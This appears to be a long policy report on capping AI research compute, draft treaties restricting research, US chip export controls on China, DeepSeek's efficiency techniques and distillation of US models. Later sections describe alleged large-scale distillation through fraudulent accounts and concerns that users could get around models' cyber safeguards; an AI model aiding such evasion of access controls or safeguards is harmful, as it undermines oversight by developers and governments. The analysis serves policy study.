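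Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, estimated compute's contribution from US industry statistics instead. They assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1 and inferred from payrolls in research organizations that compute has a weight of about 0.20. This low weight helps explain why AI papers and patents doubled only every ten years while computing power doubled every two. With this weight, a tenfold cut in compute would leave 63% of research output, compared with 22% under the two-thirds weight that AI developers' own spending suggests.

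### When AI does the research

All three estimates assume that humans do the research. If AI systems do much of the research, progress might speed up even under a cap, because each improvement in AI would also produce better researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating with no additional compute or staff.

Their answer uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point over the 16 points the company's models had gained since early 2025. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but the effect is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute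 used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) separates gains in capability, which let AI do a larger share of research tasks, from gains in efficiency, which let it do more per unit of compute. Sustained acceleration requires both, because efficiency gains alone would be limited by the tasks left to humans, and capability gains alone would spread a fixed supply of compute over more and more tasks.

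For each kind of gain, Tadepalli calculates a return that must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. The return on efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. The return on capability is 3.45, an estimate based largely on how quickly AI has learned to complete longer software tasks. Both figures are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22, respectively. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%.

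Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to slow AI should concentrate on efficiency. Cutting the return by about 6% would prevent sustained acceleration at the central estimate, but the cut would have to be about 60% at the top of the interval. Because the model leaves out experiments, it cannot show whether capping them would have this effect. Regulators would also have trouble targeting efficiency research, because the same work makes harmless AI products cheaper to run.

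### Treaties that limit research too

Some proponents of a worldwide halt include research in their plans because they doubt compute caps. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They favored building the legal and technical means to halt frontier development everywhere, but conceded that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and would not be a complete strategy.

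*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions by its technical body.

| Activity | Draft rule |
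|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including any further training of existing models | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Clusters of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in declared facilities, under monitoring |

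The upper limit, 10²⁴ operations, is a third of what DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster therefore could not train a large model in a reasonable time.

Someone with 16 H100s could still do a great deal of research, since eight would have been enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalog. The draft treaty therefore also requires governments to ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as research on training one model across scattered computers. It would allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

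Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. First, algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year, and after three years at that rate, less than one H100 could do what once took 16. Second, some advances arrive suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold, and the 352-fold estimate at 2023 budgets makes this argument much stronger. Third, someone may find an approach to AI that needs far less compute than current methods.

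Governments could instead lower the cap as algorithms improve. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency with the power to do this. If efficiency kept tripling every year, the agency would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²² in a little over four years to hold capabilities steady. It would soon have to monitor computers that ordinary people own.

### Checking that nobody is doing forbidden research

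Scher knows of no way to find every cluster as small as eight H100s. Scher's 2026 paper still lists 28 ways to check compliance, including whistleblower rewards, interviews, search warrants and automated code reviews. Frontier research may depend on only tens of thousands of people, which would make them easier to monitor than chips.

One of the more promising methods is to have the inspectors who would already be monitoring large clusters check the code for any technique that was not public when the treaty began. A secret team might invent a better algorithm on a few chips, but would want a large cluster to build a powerful model with that algorithm. This method would not stop a government with a large secret data center, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

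Scher guesses that criminal penalties and lost investment would reduce research effort to 1–10% of its previous level. If algorithms now improve threefold a year and progress falls in proportion to effort, they would improve by 1–12% a year. If instead $\lambda$, the measure of duplicated work in Whitfill and Wu's model, is one half, they would improve by 12–42% a year. At 42%, efficiency would triple in a little over three years.

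The technology for monitoring chips is not ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 proposed mechanisms and found that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. They include meters inside chips that count operations and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Classifiers can already recognize AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use, but researchers have not systematically tested them against people trying to hide their training. The MIRI draft would begin with inspectors who have physical access to the chips, which avoids the wait but makes the treaty more intrusive.

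AI systems that do research make all of this harder. An AI system cannot become a whistleblower in the way an unhappy employee can, and anyone with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can copy it onto other chips. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a halt should come before AI could automate much of its own development, because governments would otherwise have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was making better research decisions than the company's human researchers 64% of the time, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Scher's later list of measures accordingly includes monitoring what people ask models to do and restricting chips to approved models.

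### Scientific freedom

The proposed checks would change the way many scientists work. Researchers at high-risk organizations might have to register projects in advance, submit results before publication, install monitoring software and work in secure rooms without their phones. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a private company in sole control of superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom.

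Governments already restrict some research. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody produces it, and officials can block the publication of patent applications that threaten national security. But nuclear weapon design is a much narrower subject than machine learning. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, and a reviewer looking for dangerous research could easily have approved it. Scher acknowledges that nobody can reliably predict where a line of research will lead. A censor trying to block the next innovation like the transformer would probably have to block a lot of harmless work too.

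Whether these restrictions are worth their drawbacks depends mainly on how likely catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and think the actual danger is high. Someone who shares their estimate may find the restrictions modest, while someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely has little reason to accept them.

### Unused chips and unused ideas

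Critics of caps also point out that a cap may store up progress instead of preventing it. While the cap lasts, factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas. When it ends, developers can use this accumulated stock, known as an overhang, all at once, and AI may advance faster than governments and safety researchers can handle.

Its size depends on what else governments restrict. Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose governments freeze the size of training runs for two years and then lift the cap in a day. If the largest run can use the same share of the world's chips as before, its effective compute can immediately grow by these factors:

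| | Algorithms triple in efficiency each year | Algorithms stand still |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stock grows 3.3-fold each year | 98 | 11 |
| Chip stock stands still | 9 | 1 |

Without a cap, effective compute would have grown 98-fold over the same two years, so the overhang does not put AI ahead of where it would have been. But it compresses two years of growth into the length of the next training run, with no intermediate models to learn from. Governments that end the cap deliberately could reduce the shock by raising it in steps, but a treaty's collapse would release the whole overhang at once.

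The top left figure is probably too high. Chip makers would have less reason to expand if nobody could train larger models, although they could still sell chips for running existing ones. Ideas are also harder to stockpile than chips, because researchers could not test them at full scale until the cap ended, and some would fail.

The effect of a cap also depends on the kind of ideas researchers find. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is $\min(A,T)\times T$, where $A$ is the quality of algorithms and $T$ is training compute. If $T$ is capped at 10, raising $A$ from 10 to 50 leaves capability at 100. If the cap then rises to 100, capability jumps to 5,000, compared with 1,000 without the better algorithms. But researchers under a long cap would have little reason to look for algorithms they could not use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that they would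 instead develop methods that make better use of small training runs. Such methods would weaken the cap while it lasted and leave less of an overhang when it ended.

A ban on research would reduce the stock of ideas but not of chips. The MIRI draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can continue using existing AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that abandoned the treaty might then build superintelligence before others could intervene. They estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

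## US chip controls on China, October 2022 to October 2026

Caps on research compute are still proposals, but the United States has limited China's access to AI chips since October 2022. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that took about a tenth of the chip time Meta had used for a comparable one. Many commentators concluded that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. That is true only if the controls left DeepSeek short of compute and the shortage prompted research the company would not have done otherwise.

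### What each rule measured

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued a rule requiring a license for chips that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing performance. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800.

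The rule covered only chips that met both conditions. Nvidia therefore cut the speed of the H100's links to other chips from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s, kept its arithmetic speed the same, and sold the result in China as the H800.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link test and covered any data-center chip that scored at least 4,800, however slow its links. The new rule also covered chips that scored at least 1,600 and had a high performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without the density test, buyers could have assembled the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping a lower tier of chips.

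Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored about 2,370 and had a density of about 2.9. The lower tier began at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2, so the H20 was just on the permitted side, as many Japanese cars were at the weight thresholds. It had less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its faster memory made it good at running trained models. According to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, the Trump administration barred the H20 in April 2025 and promised licenses for it three months later.

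The Biden administration's last major rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025, set national quotas for chip imports, partly to stop Chinese firms from obtaining compute through third countries. Through 2027, most countries could import chips with a total performance score of about 790 million, roughly 50,000 H100s, unless the buyers qualified for an exception. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, so there is no evidence of how well its national quotas would have worked.

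The US loosened the controls on January 15, 2026, when *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect. Officials now decide case by case whether to license chips scoring below 21,000 with memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, instead of presuming refusal. Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory, qualifies for this review. A seller may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to US customers, and must show that the exports will not delay US orders. An independent US laboratory must test the chips. Chinese-owned buyers outside China still face a presumption of refusal.

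| Rule | What it measured | Nvidia chip it left open to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Link speed and processing performance together | H800 |
| October 2023 | Processing performance and performance density | H20 |
| January 2025 (never enforced) | Total performance shipped to each country | None added |
| January 2026 | Processing performance, memory bandwidth and share of US sales | H200, with a license |

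Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues estimate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the last change could cut the performance gap between controlled and available chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

### Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips

In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July another official said that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

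By then the main obstacle to H200 sales was the Chinese government, whose planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve every purchase. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 chips each, out of US allowances of up to 100,000. Chinese regulators wanted buyers to keep most of the rest in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

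Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. In November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Beijing says it is concerned about dependence on US technology. Keeping Nvidia out also gives Chinese chip makers a larger market, which in Acemoglu's theory draws inventors towards their products. It also makes the effects of the US controls harder to measure, because from early 2026 the shortage of Nvidia chips in mainland China was partly the Chinese government's choice.

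### How DeepSeek saved compute

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes four main ways in which the company's engineers economized on chips, memory and the H800's slow links.

The first is a design called mixture of experts. A conventional model uses all its parameters, or weights, to process each token (a word or part of a word). Most layers of V3 instead contain 256 small networks called experts. A router picks eight of them for each token, and one more expert handles every token. V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. But the experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to its experts and back in layer after layer. This adds traffic to the links between chips, which Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rule.

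The second method compresses attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. A model that is writing text stores two lists of numbers, keys and values, for every token so far, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In V3, the standard method would store about 33,000 numbers per token in each of the 61 layers. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores 576 and expands them when needed. At two bytes per number, a 100,000-token document would take up about 400 gigabytes under the standard method and 7 with compression. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The saving matters more when people use the model than in training.

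DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory, and the H800 can multiply them twice as fast, but rounding errors can build up and spoil training. The engineers limited the errors by scaling the numbers in small blocks, adding up results at higher precision and keeping sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In their tests, the model's prediction error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit version's.

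Finally, DeepSeek wrote its own code for moving data between chips. Each server holds eight H800s joined by Nvidia's links, and a slower network connects the servers. The router could send a token to experts on at most four servers. The token's data crossed the slower network once per server, and the faster links inside then passed it to the right chips. The engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor groups to manage this traffic, and scheduled the work so that the others kept calculating while data was in transit.

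### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for about eight weeks, using 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The technical report states that this figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and trial experiments.

It also excludes salaries and the cost of owning the chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 2,048 H100s would cost around $64 million. If DeepSeek's final run used 10% of its research compute, as OpenAI's final runs reportedly did in 2024, the whole program would have taken about 28 million chip-hours. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

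V3 still took impressively few chip-hours to train. Meta reported 30.84 million H100 hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, and V3 beat that model on most of the tests that DeepSeek published. Meta used 11 times as many hours as DeepSeek to train on roughly the same amount of text. Its model also uses 11 times as many parameters on each token, because it is not a mixture of experts. The two ratios match partly by luck, since the companies used their chips differently, but the match suggests that mixture of experts accounts for most of the saving. DeepSeek's other methods helped mainly by keeping extra traffic between chips from using up that saving and by reducing the compute needed to run the finished model.

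### Whether the controls caused this research

Most of these methods had earlier versions, and the people who developed them had no shortage of advanced chips.

| Method | What it mainly saves | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | Google researchers applied it to large language models in 2017 |
| Compressed attention | Memory when running a model | Google researchers published a simpler method in 2023 |
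| 8-bit training | Arithmetic and memory | Nvidia, Arm and Intel proposed a format in 2022 |
| Custom communication code | Time spent waiting for data | General techniques, which DeepSeek adapted to its own cluster |

US laboratories were also working on efficiency. In February 2024 Google announced that Gemini 1.5 used mixture of experts. When OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024, it said the price per token had fallen 99% since a weaker 2022 model, although prices can fall for reasons other than efficiency. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly in line with the existing cost trend. He wrote that it came close to US models seven to ten months older and cost a good deal less, but that the difference in cost was far smaller than people had suggested. Amodei supports the controls and runs a competitor, so he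 is not neutral, but his account agrees with the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that independent researchers report.

DeepSeek's interest in cheap computing also predates the controls. In 2021 High-Flyer, the hedge fund that DeepSeek grew out of, built a cluster of 10,000 A100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. Its engineers later reported that the cluster performed about as well as Nvidia's own system at half the cost. So DeepSeek would probably have looked for savings even with unlimited access to H100s.

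Other evidence suggests that the chip shortage pushed DeepSeek to use compute more efficiently. Meta, which had plenty of chips, considered mixture of experts for Llama 3 but chose a conventional design that it expected to train more stably. A laboratory with ample compute has less reason to accept a harder training process to save it, but DeepSeek did accept one. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem," according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

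Liang also estimated that year that the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, with a factor of two coming from weaker model designs and training methods and another factor of two from less efficient use of data. By his estimate, DeepSeek was trying to catch up with foreign efficiency as much as to surpass it.

The effect of the 2022 rule is clearest in the communication code. The H800 had the H100's arithmetic speed but less than half its link speed, and DeepSeek's engineers have written that they designed their servers and software partly to compensate. They also used mixture of experts, which sends more data over those links. Slow links alone would have been a reason to avoid that design, so the choice makes more sense if they were trying to save arithmetic because they had too few chips or too little money. The controls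 contributed to the chip shortage, but so did DeepSeek's position as a young company competing with Meta and Google.

In early 2025 DeepSeek published much of its code, so laboratories that had never faced the controls could use it. Meta's next models, released that April, were mixtures of experts, and Meta trained the largest with 8-bit numbers. Meta may have planned to use both techniques before DeepSeek's V3 appeared.

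### Repositories, papers and patents

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a broader response in activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, around the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the chip rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They counted forks, the copies that programmers make of a project to use or change it. Around these events, weekly forks of each language-model project rose by an average of 0.143 in activity they associated with China and by 0.012 in US activity.

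GitHub seldom records where a programmer lives, so the researchers inferred location from the time of day. They counted activity before 18:00 as Chinese and later activity as American. If they used universal time, in which GitHub keeps its public records, the "Chinese" group covers 18 hours of the day, including the whole European working day and the American morning. The difference between the groups may be real, but it is not clearly a difference between China and the United States.

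The effect of the December 2024 chip rule is also hard to isolate because DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, within five weeks of the rule. A famous new Chinese model would lead people to copy language-model projects even without the rule. In addition, forks measure adoption rather than invention, since a programmer can copy Meta's code without inventing anything.

The study's evidence on papers is more relevant to the question. Jin and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with saving compute, such as compression and faster training, and found that China's output of these papers rose relative to the United States' after the October 2022 rule. However, they compared the number of such papers, not their share of each country's AI research. Suppose a tenth of AI papers in both countries concern efficiency, and China's annual total doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 while the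 American total stays at 1,000. The two countries start with 100 efficiency papers each, and China ends up with 100 more than the United States, though the share is still a tenth in both.

The papers start in 2022, so only three quarters before the rule are available to establish a trend. ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks after the rule and set off a boom in research on language models. Many of these models are too large for university computers, which gave researchers everywhere a reason to study smaller and cheaper ones. Many of the search terms concern adapting or running a finished model on modest hardware, which is a different problem from training a frontier model with fewer chips.

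Jin and colleagues searched US patents for the names of AI models, so their search cannot show what Chinese firms invented. They found many references to American models and almost none to Chinese ones. They suggest that legal caution keeps companies from disclosing that they use Chinese models.

Jin and colleagues claim only an association between the controls and these changes. A stronger test would use the details of the rules. Between October 2022 and October 2023, Chinese firms could buy chips with full arithmetic speed but slow links between them. If the controls directed research, Chinese work on reducing traffic between chips should have grown faster than Chinese work on reducing arithmetic, and that difference should have been larger than any elsewhere.

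### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese laboratories also obtained compute that the rules were meant to deny them, through leakage rather than invention. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. AI Frontiers reports that China legally imported about 1 million of Nvidia's downgraded chips that year. On those figures, smuggling only supplemented legal imports, but it was valuable because smugglers could bring in the faster chips that Nvidia was not allowed to sell.

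In June 2025 Reuters quoted a US official who said that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. If the official was right, V3's chip-hours would still be a fair measure of the compute used in its final training run, but DeepSeek would have had more compute for experiments than the controls were supposed to allow.

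Chinese companies' use of rented chips is harder to count. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2023 that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. It responded by requiring licenses for exports to more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. But these rules governed who received a chip, so a Chinese firm could still rent time on chips that a foreign company owned. The 2026 policy requires H200 buyers to screen their remote customers, and the United States addressed rented compute more generally in November 2026.

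### Chips made in China

US controls on chip-making equipment were meant to stop China from replacing Nvidia's products with its own. In September 2023 the electronics company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, well beyond the US threshold of 14 or 16 nanometers. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that SMIC lacked the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and used older ones to print each pattern in several steps. This method took more work, but it made up for the missing machines, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had already used it for its own early 7-nanometer chips.

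Making such chips in large numbers proved harder. AI Frontiers cites the US commerce secretary's statement that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. By the end of 2024, Huawei had obtained more than 2 million from TSMC through a shell company. TSMC was its largest supplier, although it was not supposed to supply Huawei. Most of the high-speed memory in Huawei's AI processors also came from abroad. AI Frontiers concludes that the limits on equipment hurt China's chip industry more than the limits on chips hurt its AI models.

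The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend AI chips at the authorities' urging. After persistent technical problems, it went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips to run the model. By December 2026, according to the technology news site TechNode, DeepSeek was saying that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Running a model for users depends less on the links between chips than training does, so Chinese chips could replace Nvidia's for that work first.

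### The gap in compute and the gap in models

The United States has far more total compute than China. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the performance in their dataset and China 15%. The data run to March 2025, cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and show where machines are, not who uses them. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more power for the same work.

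Chinese models have stayed much closer to American ones than these figures might suggest. In July 2025, AI Frontiers judged US and Chinese models fairly evenly matched on benchmarks. Epoch AI, using its Capabilities Index, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. In 2026 the best models whose weights anyone could download were Chinese, and they were some months behind the strongest closed American models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that US controls on hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI.

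If the leaders' effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a developer seven months behind has about a fifth as much, which is also the ratio of China's share to the American share in Pilz and colleagues' data. A fivefold shortage of chips would therefore produce a lag of roughly seven months if Chinese and American algorithms were equally good, so the shortage could explain the lag without any special gain in Chinese efficiency.

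The calculation is rough because it compares countries, while the size of individual training runs matters more and American compute is spread over more frontier developers. It can still help distinguish the two readings as the gap in chips grows. A developer with 7% of the leaders' compute and equally good algorithms would be about a year behind. If the leading Chinese models remain only a few months behind while data centers in China fall that far short, Chinese laboratories are making up the difference with something other than chips in China.

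Better algorithms and rented American chips may have helped Chinese developers close part of the gap with American ones. Distillation may also have helped some of them, since it lets a laboratory benefit from compute that a competitor has already used.

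## Limits on access to models, and training on their outputs

When a company releases a strong AI model, it gives its competitors an input to their own research. Their engineers can use the model to write code and plan experiments, and they can train their own models on its answers. Both uses draw on compute that somebody else paid for, so a laboratory that cannot buy enough chips has good reason to seek access to a stronger model. A government that restricts chips therefore has reason to care who gets that access.

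### How companies and governments restrict access

The most basic restriction is to keep a model's weights private. The company runs the model on its own servers and sells access, so customers see the model's outputs but cannot copy or modify the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer loses this control once it publishes the weights.

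Companies with closed weights can also refuse customers in particular places. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that the company does not sell access to Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a few customers first. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Mythos, which it offered to a selected group before publicly releasing Fable, a version of the same model with more safeguards. Governments can also order a company to withdraw a model it has released.

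| Restriction | What competitors lose | What they can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | The model itself, and the chance to alter it or run it on their own chips | Its answers |
| Regional ban | Lawful access from the region | Answers they get through intermediaries |
| Staged release | The newest model, for a time | Older models |
| Government withdrawal | The model, for as long as the order lasts | Other companies' models, and answers they have already saved |

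A model's answers are harder to withhold than chips because a saved answer can be used to train any number of models, while a chip can do only one job at a time.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

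Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the order took effect immediately. The company therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

Officials worried that hostile users could get around the safeguards that stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic called the weakness narrow. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the government first let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. The company also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

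Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. Customers could switch to another company's model, or to Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. Bonnet and colleagues found the same weakness in the chip-equipment controls, when Chinese buyers turned to suppliers in Europe and Japan.

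The withdrawal is weak evidence about whether denying access slows competitors' research, because it lasted only 19 days and officials had imposed it to prevent misuse. Its main lasting effect was to change how US companies release models. A June executive order asked developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Participation is officially voluntary, but OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers.

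### Turning answers into training data

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model (the teacher), keeps the useful answers and trains a weaker model (the student) to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model works the same way, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

A Reuters review, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), covered more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI model that works through problems step by step. They translated the answers with a smaller OpenAI model, producing 10,750 examples in two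 languages, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them.

A few thousand examples can be useful because the student model has already learned language and facts from ordinary text. It lacks practice at long chains of reasoning, and good examples of those take a lot of compute to produce. A developer without a teacher model can have its own model attempt a problem many times, check the results and train on the successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and a strong one solves it half the time. To collect 5,000 correct solutions, the weak model must write 5 million answers and the strong one 10,000. The strong model's answers are also generated on its owner's chips, not the developer's. At ten cents an answer, the developer would pay $1,000 for them.

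A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that an expensive query to an American model can produce an example that a Chinese team then reuses many times. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and developers can use such grades to steer their own models' training.

A developer that uses distillation still needs chips to train the student and run it, and the student does not acquire all of the teacher's abilities. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, cautions that a teacher's outputs can even make a student worse, and that learning to use them well is itself a research problem. The Shanghai researchers worried that heavy reliance on distillation would discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

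### What US companies and agencies allege

Most of the documents in the Reuters review openly describe modest projects. American companies and officials allege covert efforts on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it gave a far bigger figure for Alibaba, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

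| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic alleges | When Anthropic reported them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, from May to July 2026 | September 2026 |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the four, accounts for less than 1% of the February total. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's activity while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

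Also in September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies alleged that the same four companies, plus StepFun and Z.AI, had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They said distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and greatly reduced the time and money needed to train a frontier model. They also alleged that MiniMax used Claude to write and review its own software. If so, an American model supplied research labor as well as data.

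Some of the dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek don't fit. The agencies list Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and its reasoning model, R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before any of those four came out. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, came out early enough to have been used. The newer models could have contributed only to later updates, so they cannot explain why the original V3 took so little compute.

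The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But the chip-hours used to calculate that figure do not depend on where the data came from.

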